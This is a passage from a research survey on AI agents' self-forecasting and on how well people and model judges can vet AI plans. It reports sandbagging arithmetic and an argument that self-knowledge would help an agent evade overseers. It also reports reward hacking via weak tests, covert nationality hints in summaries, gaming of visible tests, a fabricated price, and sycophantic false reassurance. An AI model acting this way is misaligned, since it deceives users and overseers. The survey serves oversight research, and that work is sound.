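An overconfident forecast does harm when someone acts on it. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine contracts to write short Python programs. A model could decline a contract or accept it, earning $1 if its program worked and losing $1 if it didn't. The models had to decide without hidden reasoning, since otherwise they could have solved the problem before deciding.

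Half of the contracts were for tasks the model could do. If it accepts a share *a* of those and a share *b* of the ones it can't do, its expected profit per contract is

½ × (a − b) dollars

A model that accepts every contract earns nothing on average, and so does one that declines every contract. One that accepts only the doable contracts earns 50 cents per contract. Suppose a model becomes more cautious and accepts 80% of the doable contracts and 30% of the others. It then earns 25 cents per contract, even if its ranking of the tasks hasn't changed.

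This is roughly how the more successful models improved. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted far fewer contracts as it experienced failures, and was accepting about half by the fifth contract. Its profits rose, although it got no better at telling the tasks apart. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn more, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made about zero profit. But on the ninth contract every model still predicted a success rate above 50%, even though the instructions had warned that past failures were a sign of overconfidence.

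The models' decisions were fairly sensible given their own estimates. Each model mostly accepted contracts when its confidence was above some threshold and declined them otherwise, and the thresholds reflected some risk aversion. Barkan and colleagues conclude that poor estimates caused the poor decisions. But the models wrote the estimate and the decision together in a single line, so a model may have made the two agree without basing the decision on the estimate.

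In a longer test, ten models worked on up to 499 software issues and gave a new estimate after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. The models that reasoned at length were no better than the others. Kaddour and colleagues, by contrast, found that confidence fell midway. The two studies used different models and tasks. They also differed in whom they asked: Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work for its estimate, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate forecaster to look for signs of trouble.

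### Why better self-knowledge could be dangerous

An agent that knows its limits is safer to delegate to, because it can decline a task or ask for help. Barkan and colleagues point out that the same knowledge would help an agent with harmful aims. A failed step in a cyberattack can alert the defenders, so an attacker benefits from an agent that can predict which steps will fail. An agent trying to evade its overseers would benefit from this ability in the same way.

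They make a similar argument about sandbagging, which means deliberately scoring below one's true ability on a test. Suppose a model aims for a score of 50 out of 100 and estimates that it gets 90% of questions right when it tries. It tries on 56 questions and deliberately gets the rest wrong. If it really gets only 60% right when it tries, it scores about 34, and testers may notice that the score is suspiciously low.

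So overconfidence currently gives some protection against these plans, but not enough to rely on. It doesn't stop an agent from trying, and a failed attempt can do damage. The contract experiment suggests that some models can become more cautious after a few failures, and training could further change how they judge their own abilities.

### Bread on the floor

A robot has to judge both whether its last action worked and whether the whole task will succeed. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested these judgments in simulated homes. Eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, each attempted 100 tasks, from waving to washing one's face and then eating bread. Before each action, the model received an image and a written list of the visible objects. It then reported which of the task's requirements it had met so far, whether its last action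 had helped, and which requirements it would meet by the end. It also gave its confidence in each answer.

In about half of the runs, the simulator made something go wrong without an error message. In one of these runs, the agent dropped its bread before eating it. It saw its empty hand, concluded that it had eaten the bread, and reported progress with 88% confidence, although the bread was visible on the floor and the agent's recorded hunger hadn't changed. In another run, an agent picked up an eggplant, ate it and counted this towards the goal of eating bread.

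All eight models overestimated their progress late in the task, by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points. They also often failed to detect when they had lost earlier progress, such as when they were no longer holding a mop. Judging progress is easier early in a task, because "no progress" is usually the right answer.

Forecasts of the final result improved, unlike in the coding study. The models typically began by predicting near-complete success and then lowered their estimates. All eight were more accurate after the task than before it, though they generally still overestimated how much they had completed. Their accuracy probably improved because they could see much of what their actions had done, whereas the coding forecasters couldn't run the patch.

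The models' confidence did help predict whether they would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.87 for forecasts made before the task. That is higher than in the coding study, but the tasks varied much more in difficulty, which made likely successes easier to tell from likely failures. Rescaling the confidence reduced the calibration error of Gemini's pre-task forecasts from 49% to 7%. A robot's operator could therefore use low confidence as a reason to check on it, but the stated percentages are not reliable estimates of its chance of success.

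### Does overconfidence persist in newer models?

It does on difficult, open-ended work. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. The models could test their designs on some cases, but the final score came from hidden ones. After each run, the same model read the log and predicted the hidden score on a scale from 0 (no better than the starting design) to 100 (an estimate of the best attainable). The prompt described the difference between the two sets of cases.

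All 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, predicted scores that were too high, by 21 points on average. Their 80% intervals contained the true score only 55% of the time. The errors didn't consistently shrink as ability rose. Beam 1.0, one of the weakest models, had the smallest average error, 13 points, and Gemini 4 Argon, which ranked eighth, had the largest, 40 points.

The agents were better at judging which of their attempts was best. Choosing the attempt with the highest forecast captured 41% of the gain available from choosing the best attempt in hindsight. Their main error was underestimating how much their scores would fall from the visible cases to the hidden ones. They predicted a drop of 5.5 points, but the actual drop was 18. When Cole and colleagues gave finished runs on two tasks another hour, telling the agents to validate every change produced no better results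 than a neutral instruction, probably because the agents were still testing on the same visible cases.

When a task comes with a precise check, recent models can report honestly and accurately whether they completed it. *AutoformBench* (2026) asked agents to write mathematics in Lean, a language in which a program can verify proofs. Their final reports of whether they had solved a problem matched the grader in 2,959 of 2,969 cases, and all ten errors were false claims of success. The agents made these reports after attempting the problems, so the results provide little evidence about whether they could have predicted the outcome.

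In a preliminary study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, agents rebuilt existing programs and then estimated their own scores. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 guessed about 20 points too high on average, while Claude Opus 5 usually guessed too low, typically by more than 10 points. Opus 5's real scores averaged about 97%, so it had almost no room to overestimate them. Its lack of overconfidence may be due as much to the easy tasks as to better self-knowledge.

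### What a fair test would need

The choice of tasks can make a well-calibrated agent look overconfident. Suppose an agent gives itself a 70% chance on each of 100 ordinary tasks and succeeds on 70. If a tester then drops 50 of the successes for being too easy, the agent succeeds on 40% of the remaining tasks but still predicts 70%. Cole and colleagues rejected tasks on which leading agents did well, so some of the 21-point error may come from selection. Selection can't explain all the overconfidence, since Gemini 3 Pro's average forecast of 99% would be too high for almost any useful set of coding tasks.

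A test should therefore include easy, hard and impossible tasks in known proportions. *Blind Spots* (2026) compared two sets of command-line tasks and found that models lowered their forecasts on the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell. On the easier set, the gap between predicted and actual success ranged from 13 points for GLM-5.2 to 38 for the small Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder set, it ranged from 15 to 41.

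The test should also compare the agent's forecasts with its track record. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded on 35% of Kaddour and colleagues' tasks, and forecasting a 35% chance of success for every task would have given a Brier score of 0.23 (lower is better). The model's own forecasts were worse, scoring 0.33 before the work, 0.40 after it and 0.31 with adversarial review. A real user would have to estimate the success rate from earlier tasks.

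Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, for giving confidence estimates that matched the eventual outcome. In a simulated household, this cut the model's calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing its success rate. The model learned to predict from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much worse at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Both abilities are useful, but an overseer would need the second to decide when to stop a run and start again.

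Estimates made during a run need another control, because failing runs often last longer. In recorded runs of the untrained model, Hathidara could predict the outcome from just the number of steps and the length of the output, with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86. In two of three environments, this was at least as accurate as the trained model's confidence. An agent that merely becomes more pessimistic with every step could seem to judge its chances well. Comparing attempts at the same task and the same step removes this advantage.

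It also matters how early an agent recognises failure, because a warning on the last step comes too late to save any resources. *BAGEN* (2026) scores this by asking at each turn whether the agent can still finish within its remaining budget.

Finally, the test should record what the agent does as well as the probability it states. In *Done, But Still Working* (2026), researchers asked a coding agent, just after its own tests had passed, whether it would submit its patch. It said yes in only 6–7% of 439 cases and usually carried on checking. When it carried on, the patch already passed the hidden tests in 61–72% of cases.

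## Can people reviewing AI proposals tell which plans will work?

When an agent can't reliably judge its own chances, whoever approves its work has to decide whether it should go ahead. If nobody can undo an action, like the disk edits that left a machine unable to start, the overseer can't simply let the agent try and then check the result. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that testing an agent beforehand is of limited help, because nobody can list every sequence of actions that a flexible agent might take. Someone therefore has to judge risky actions while they are still proposals.

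Some training methods need such forecasts too, because they reward a step when an overseer expects it to go well.

### Training on an overseer's forecast

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the reward for its current action plus the rewards that follow. The agent can therefore learn a harmless-looking first step that makes it easier to cheat later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method that removes the incentive to learn such steps. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In each situation s, training favours the action a with the highest

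r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Rewards from later steps don't count, so any foresight has to come from the overseer. The overseer also has to decide on approval without using what happened after the agent acted.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote code and was rewarded according to how many of those tests the code passed. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but so simple that bad code could pass them. When it was trained with MONA instead, its code scored lower on its own tests but higher on a thorough set of hidden tests.

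MONA's weak point is a wrong forecast. Suppose an agent can either repair a damaged database in place or restore a backup, and approval equals the overseer's estimated chance of success (the numbers are invented):

| Option | Overseer's estimate | True chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Repair in place | 80% | 30% |
| Restore the backup | 60% | 60% |

Ordinary training would eventually teach the agent that restoring the backup works more often. With MONA, the agent learns to repair in place and keeps doing so however often the repair fails, because the failure comes after the rewarded step. If the overseer had been 20 points too optimistic about both options, the agent would still have learned the right one. MONA therefore depends more on the overseer's discrimination than on its calibration.

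False rejections are also a problem, because the agent won't learn a good plan that the overseer doubts. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", which top Go players first took for a blunder. An agent trained with MONA would have had trouble learning it.

Random errors in the overseer's forecasts may be tolerable. Farquhar and colleagues added noise to these forecasts in a small grid world. With more noise, the agent had to plan further ahead by itself to do the task well, but even at high noise, at least one planning distance gave good results without cheating. Systematic errors are more worrying because MONA still rewards an agent for convincing the overseer that a step will work, so training can favor steps that the overseer wrongly expects to work. Something similar happened when Lin, Wang and colleagues trained one model to propose experiments that another model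 rated highly.

Overseers can't safely make up for poor foresight by basing approval on results. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with an agent that had to summarise loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality. A fixed model made each loan decision from the summary, and the result of that decision determined the approval. The agent learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries. Better foresight therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as prediction markets or research done before approval. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, but its usefulness for later ones will depend on how well overseers can tell good plans from bad ones.

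### Picking the more helpful of two plans

*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) compares the plans people prefer with the plans that help them. Using Planorama, an interface built for the study, 126 users worked on 300 maths and trivia questions, each with two step-by-step plans written by a language model. Users first said which plan they thought would help them more. They then received one of the two at random and had three minutes to answer the question by following it. This produced 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to carry out a plan.

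Balepur and colleagues counted a plan as more helpful if it led to faster and more accurate answers, after adjusting for each user's skill. The table shows how often various signals correctly predicted which plan was more helpful. Guessing would be right half the time. Reward models are trained to score answers, usually based on people's preferences.

| Signal | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Plan most users preferred | 52.0% | 55.7% |
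| Plan GPT-4o preferred | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Plan that worked better for a GPT-4o agent | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| Plan preferred by each of six reward models | 51–60% | 51–53% |

These figures probably understate how well people and models judged the plans. Users attempted each plan only about seven times on average, so a plan sometimes counted as more helpful by chance. Users were also about as fast and accurate with the plan they had preferred as with the one they had rejected, and this result doesn't have the same problem.

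The text of a plan often didn't show why it would work or fail. One question asked which country invented the sport played by the Auckland Aces. Users preferred a plan that looked this up in a single search, but for one user that search led to an irrelevant page. The other plan split the question into two searches, and everyone who used it answered correctly. Users also tended to prefer shorter plans. On trivia questions, they preferred plans that repeated words from the question, though this repetition didn't reliably make a plan more helpful.

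Nearly all of the plans in Planorama could work, so its results don't show that people fail to recognise infeasible plans. In 100 failed attempts with the least helpful plans, people usually failed because they carried out a correct step badly. Spotting a plan that can't work is easier than choosing between two workable ones, so an overseer might do better at it.

### Trusting a plausible plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested a judgment closer to approving a plan. The researchers showed 248 people plans that GPT-3.5-turbo, an old and weak model, had written for six simulated everyday tasks. They had chosen three tasks with sound plans and three with flawed ones. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to give a correct result when carried out.

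The table covers the 63 participants who could neither edit the plans nor intervene while the agent worked.

| Task | Researchers' rating of the plan | Participants who trusted it | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Sound | 87% | 98% |
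| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

On average, participants trusted 86% of the flawed plans and 87% of the sound ones, so their trust barely depended on whether a plan was sound. Some of that trust was reasonable, since the credit card plan usually worked despite its flaw. The currency plan never worked, because it put two transactions into one step and the agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed one. To catch this flaw, participants had to know about that limit as well as read the plan. The Japan plan was sound, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request.

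Letting people change the plans had mixed effects. Editing raised the success rate on the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%, but lowered it on the alarm task from about 92% to 78%. On the Japan trip, about 22% were correct when people could step in while the agent was working, compared with about 5% when they couldn't. Neither editing nor stepping in made people's trust more accurate.

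### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

The participants in that study were ordinary users who spent a few minutes on each task. Experts judging research proposals in their own field might do better. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested this with ideas for new ways of prompting language models. Experts wrote 19 of the ideas and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 24. Reviewers first scored all the ideas without knowing who wrote which. Then 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea, spending 103 hours on average, and wrote a short paper about it. A panel of 58 reviewers scored the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

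| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures but ended up scoring lower. Their scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. The final gap wasn't statistically significant, so the study shows that reviewers overrated the AI ideas, but not that those ideas were worse.

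Across individual ideas, scores before and after the work were mostly only weakly correlated, so the steady averages for human ideas don't mean that reviewers could tell which of them would work. AI ideas that had seemed more exciting at first tended to seem less exciting afterwards.

Some reviewers had scored ideas on how valuable they would be if they succeeded, and one wrote that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". Reviewers of the finished papers noticed problems that almost nobody had raised when reviewing the proposals, such as high computing requirements and missing comparisons with existing methods.

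Few of the ideas were impossible to carry out. Of the 66 researchers who signed up, only one stopped because the idea was too vague to use. But the AI ideas were less realistic about resources. Six called for people, such as native speakers of several languages, to rate the results, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. In one case, one reviewer praised the plan to use native speakers, and a later reviewer criticised the paper for not using them. Leaving out these six ideas didn't change the main result, so optimism about resources explains only a small part of the drop.

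### Errors that survive a look at the finished work

People reviewing finished work have more evidence than people reviewing a plan, but they still miss many errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) describes three studies of people using a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a technology company. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had made up an estimate of the child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

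In the second study, participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the two displays, so the display may not explain the whole gap.

The third study tested an improved version of that list against the agent's ordinary record of its work. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the improved list and 73% with the ordinary record. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either one, and that the small gain came from rejecting two fewer correct answers. Participants found errors faster with the improved list, but when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6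 with the ordinary record.

A larger experiment found the same kind of confidence among programmers. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't detect. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28% of these silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their earlier results. In 34 of the 43 cases where a defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

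Most participants did try to check the code. The 71 attempts with usable results broke down as follows:

| Stage | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond running the supplied checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more defects in other ways.) One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

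### Failures that reviewers do catch

The same experiment is also the best evidence that review can work. When participants produced evidence that exposed a defect, they recognised the defect in 30 of 35 cases. Their main difficulty was knowing what to test. They also readily noticed defects that made the supplied checks fail, where a comment pointed out the problem. Reviewers are therefore likely to catch a failure that produces an error message or contradicts a requirement they think to check.

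More experienced programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Successful attempts took almost twice as long as unsuccessful ones, but that includes time spent repairing the code, so it doesn't prove that slower reviewers catch more.

A recent failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

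An overseer reading a plan has fewer of these aids. The overseer has no code to run, and an obstacle such as an unhelpful search result may not show up until someone tries the step. The overseer can still check the facts the plan relies on, if the plan makes clear what they are.

### Waypoint

In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) designed a planning tool for coding agents around that idea. They first interviewed ten software practitioners about the plans agents write before changing any code. Six skimmed these plans, limited the time they spent on them or approved them with little review, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One had seen so many confirmation requests that they had got used to pressing "Enter, Enter, Enter". Mitchell and colleagues call this approval fatigue. They also argue that long use of automated systems weakens the skills overseers need, though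 much of the evidence they review isn't about agents.

Careful reading wouldn't always have revealed that a plan was unworkable. One practitioner described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki. Another said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head".

With Waypoint, the agent studies the code without changing it and then writes a structured plan. The plan lists what the agent inspected and what it couldn't reach. It labels each important assumption as supported by the code, supported by a named outside source, to be checked later, or unsupported. It also records major decisions with the alternatives the agent rejected, and ends each stage with completion criteria. In a plan for moving a piano, "the piano fits round the landing" would be labeled unsupported until somebody measured the stairs.

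The developer can reject an assumption, comment on a line, edit the text or add a criterion, and then send the plan back for revision. The agent starts work only after the developer accepts the plan. It then has to record evidence for each criterion it can check itself and leave the others to a person.

Sixteen developers planned one new feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary planning mode of Claude Code or Codex. With Waypoint, they asked for tests or other evidence 20 times, compared with six without it, and corrected or added required behaviour 15 times, compared with seven. Reviewing and revising took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 without it. Developers were more willing to let the agent carry out the Waypoint plan, but they scored no better on a short quiz about the code and the plan.

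Agents then carried out all 32 plans without human help. Felder and colleagues checked whether the agents had followed the requests that developers added to the accepted plans, counting only requests that could be verified in the code or records. Agents followed 31 of 33 such requests with Waypoint and 11 of 18 without it. Six of the seven requests missed without Waypoint concerned planned tests, final checks or delivering the work in stages. The two sets of requests differed, and Waypoint also gave the agent extra instructions while it worked, so the better results can't be attributed to the review process alone. Carrying out a plan cost $4.15 on average with Waypoint and $3.29 without it.

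This evaluation doesn't show whether Waypoint helps people reject infeasible plans, because there were probably none to reject. All 32 finished programs passed every test of the requested behaviour, and so did 16 that agents wrote without any plan. The developers' greater willingness to proceed was therefore harmless here, but it could be a problem with worse plans, since their measured understanding hadn't improved. A more direct test would include some plans with false assumptions, such as that a connection will work when the company's network blocks it, and count how often developers stopped those plans and how often they stopped sound ones.

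## How far can an overseer rely on a model to judge another model's plan?

People reviewing AI proposals miss many flaws, and agents work faster than anyone can read. A second model can at least read everything, so overseers are likely to ask one for a verdict. The model's accuracy on an ordinary test is a poor guide to how far they can trust it, because its verdict may change depending on who asks, and other models may make the same mistakes.

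### Fifty requests for a reality check

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter, spent 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT about a mathematical theory he thought he had discovered. *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by DT Next, describes the conversation. ChatGPT told Brooks he could use the theory to build a levitation machine, and gave him shopping links for laboratory equipment. It also said it had broken industry-standard encryption, although its programs had made little headway. Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him every time.

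Brooks then described the work to Google's Gemini in a new conversation, and Gemini put the chance of it being real at "approaching 0%". The journalists gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 excerpts from the original conversation, each under 20 messages long, and asked for the next reply. Both went along with the theory, much as ChatGPT had. So the verdict probably depended more on the preceding conversation than on the choice of model. However, Brooks already had doubts when he wrote to Gemini, and his wording may have shown them.

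This is a single case, and *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that Brooks is now suing OpenAI. But anyone who has spent weeks developing a plan with a chatbot is in a similar position. They would do better to ask for a verdict in a new chat, with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations switched off.

Training can make flattery worse. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. People sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly, so training on those ratings can teach a model to endorse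 a user's plan whether or not it would work. Brooks's conversation began on 6 May, after the withdrawal, so restoring the older model hadn't solved the problem.

### Whose plan is it?

Experiments on sycophancy suggest how an overseer should ask about a plan, although they mostly use opinions, factual questions and personal advice. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that models agree more with a belief when the user states it as their own than when the prompt attributes it to someone else. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) cites evidence that models are more likely to give in to a user's feedback in conversation than when the same material appears as an evaluation task. It also cites a test in which follow-ups such as "Are you sure?" made models change their answers 46% of the time and lowered their overall performance by 17%.

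An overseer can tell the model that a stranger wrote the plan, ask for a score, and avoid challenging the score just because it is unwelcome. They can also submit the same plan twice under different names and see whether the score changes.

A model judge might also favour plans from its own model family. Kaddour and colleagues tested this with 25 coding tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches an average 74% chance of working, and Gemini 3 Pro's patches 51%. Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, at 91% compared with 72% for its own. GPT's patches succeeded more often over the full set of 100 tasks (35% compared with 22%), so both judges had some reason to rate them higher. Favouritism may have widened the 23-point gap in GPT's ratings, but it can't explain the overconfidence, since both judges overrated both sets of patches.

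### When three models agree

Asking several models should help if their mistakes differ. In the same study, GPT, Gemini and Claude each estimated their chance of solving a task before starting it. If an estimate above 50% counts as a forecast of success, all three made the same forecast on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were correct. Nearly all of them must have been forecasts of success, because Gemini's estimates averaged 99%. The 13% is lower than any single model's success rate, possibly because each model was forecasting its own attempt, and one could succeed where another failed.

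When the models were given finished patches and told to look for bugs, they agreed on only 44% of the tasks, but 38% of those agreements were correct. Wrong agreements fell from about 76 to 27 per 100 tasks.

Newer and more accurate judges also share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs where the right choice was known. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56.

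For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With three judges and a correlation of 0.56, the formula gives 1.4. It measures how much information the votes contain and doesn't directly predict how often a majority vote will be right. The majority was right 93.3% of the time, only about one percentage point better than the average judge. On 300 harder pairs from a safety dataset, the judges averaged 71% and their majority vote scored 68%.

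Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models. Small open models' errors were much less correlated with those of the leading models (0.07), but the small models were also much less accurate. A panel of six leading models and five small ones scored 91.5%, lower than GPT, Claude or Grok each scored alone.

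These judges were comparing answers, but the same arithmetic applies to approving plans. In the earlier example of 100 plans, the judge accepted 90% of the plans that would work and 40% of those that would fail. Suppose the overseer adds a second judge with the same accuracy and approves only plans that both accept. If each judge accepts a share *a* of a group of plans, the share that both accept is a² + ρa(1 − a), where ρ is the correlation between their errors. The overseer would approve 16% of the bad plans if the judges' errors were independent and 29% if the correlation were 0.56.

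| | Good plans approved (of 30) | Bad plans approved (of 70) | Approved plans that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 27 | 28 | 51% |
| Two judges, independent errors | 24 | 11 | 32% |
| Two judges, errors correlated at 0.56 | 26 | 21 | 44% |

The second judge still helps, but much less than an overseer who assumed independence would expect.

Adding more judges soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. The right answers were those chosen by a majority of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable disagreements. More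 sophisticated ways to combine the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the right answers.

Looking for contradictions doesn't solve this either. A contradiction shows that a model is wrong about something, but *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that a consistent shared error leaves no contradiction to find. If two models both wrongly assume that a company's network allows a certain connection, everything they say about the plan may still be consistent. To find the mistake, someone has to look up the network's rules or try the connection.

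### Training against a judge

A planner that gets several tries can get past a judge without writing better plans. Suppose a planner can write only bad plans, and the judge accepts 40% of them. If the planner submits a new plan after each rejection and the judge's errors on different plans are independent, the judge has a 92% chance of accepting one within five tries. The same kind of selection led GPT-4 to approve most of the invalid final plans in the 2023 Blocksworld experiment.

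Training can make this worse, because the planner learns to write more of the plans that the judge overrates. Developers still have a strong reason to train on predicted outcomes. Lin and colleagues, who trained a model to propose AI experiments, estimate that running all 25,600 proposals in a typical training run would cost more than $16 million. But their predictor became worse than chance when its records stayed fixed. For example, it predicted that a change to the training method of a small model called Nanochat would bring a gain of between 0.7 and 1.25 on a scaled measure, but the change led to a loss of 1.46. The share of the proposer's Nanochat proposals that used this change rose from 30% to 79%. In a parallel run, the researchers tested the change and added the result to the predictor's records, and the share fell to 8%.

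In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) measured how much training on predicted rewards lowers an agent's final performance. They trained agents to enter machine-learning competitions, using an untrained copy of the agent's own model to predict how each entry would score. The table shows the average leaderboard percentile of their larger agent, which has 9 billion parameters, on competitions it hadn't trained on.

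| Rewards used in training | Machine-learning tasks | Data-science tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 9.6 | 23.9 |
| Predicted only | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| Real only | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| About 10% real, the rest predicted | 16.8 | 29.5 |
| The same mix, with corrections | 21.6 | 32.8 |

Training on predictions alone helped a good deal, so an imperfect judge can still provide useful rewards. But it worked less well than training on real results, and mixing in some real results without corrections made up only part of the difference. In the corrected version, Yang and colleagues used the real results to learn how predicted scores related to actual ones, and gave noisy predictions less weight. This version did better than training on real results alone and took 349 GPU-hours instead of 1,174.

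According to their mathematical analysis, more training on the same predictor isn't enough. Under standard assumptions, the gap between the trained agent and the best possible one has an upper bound with three parts. One part shrinks as training continues, but the other two remain. These depend on the predictor's random noise and on the square of its largest systematic error. Because this method compares attempts at the same task, an error that raises all their scores equally does no harm, but overrating some plans more than others does.

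*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves more generally that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible ways of acting is large enough. A predictor is exploitable if it ranks one way of acting above another when the real order is the reverse. A weaker form of exploitation can be avoided over a limited planning horizon.

### Checkers outside the model

One remedy is to leave the final verdict to a program that applies fixed rules, since flattery doesn't affect it. In the LLM-Modulo design, a language model proposes a plan, an outside verifier checks it, and the model tries again if the plan fails. *A Systematic Study of Large Language Models for Task and Motion Planning* (2025) describes a version for robots in which a task and motion planner checks grips and movements as well as the order of the steps.

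VAL had this role in the 2023 Blocksworld experiment, where its feedback more than doubled GPT-4's score. Valmeekam and colleagues also varied the detail of that feedback. GPT-4 solved 37 of 50 problems when the feedback showed only whether each plan was valid, and 43 when it also identified the first error. Listing every error brought no further improvement. Most of the gain therefore came from reliable feedback on whether a plan was valid, together with the chance to try again.

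Many plans have no such verifier. *Verbalized Algorithms* (2025) points out that nobody may be able to define correctness formally for an informal task, and that a verifier can check only what its formal language can express. A verifier also needs a correct description of the situation. In *SokoBench* (2026), a test based on a box-pushing puzzle, people wrote and verified the rules, but the model described each puzzle. A program checked that the description was well formed, which doesn't guarantee that it put every box in the right place. This set-up was considerably slower than having the model solve the puzzles by reasoning alone.

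*Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026) tries to handle incomplete descriptions by having a language model suggest missing facts, which the robot then tests by planning and acting. The language model is useful here without making the final judgment.

Agents can also learn to satisfy an outside checker without doing the task properly. In *SpecBench* (2026), coding agents passed nearly all the tests they could see, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on hidden tests. An overseer should therefore keep some checks hidden from the agent.

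### Simulators and small trials

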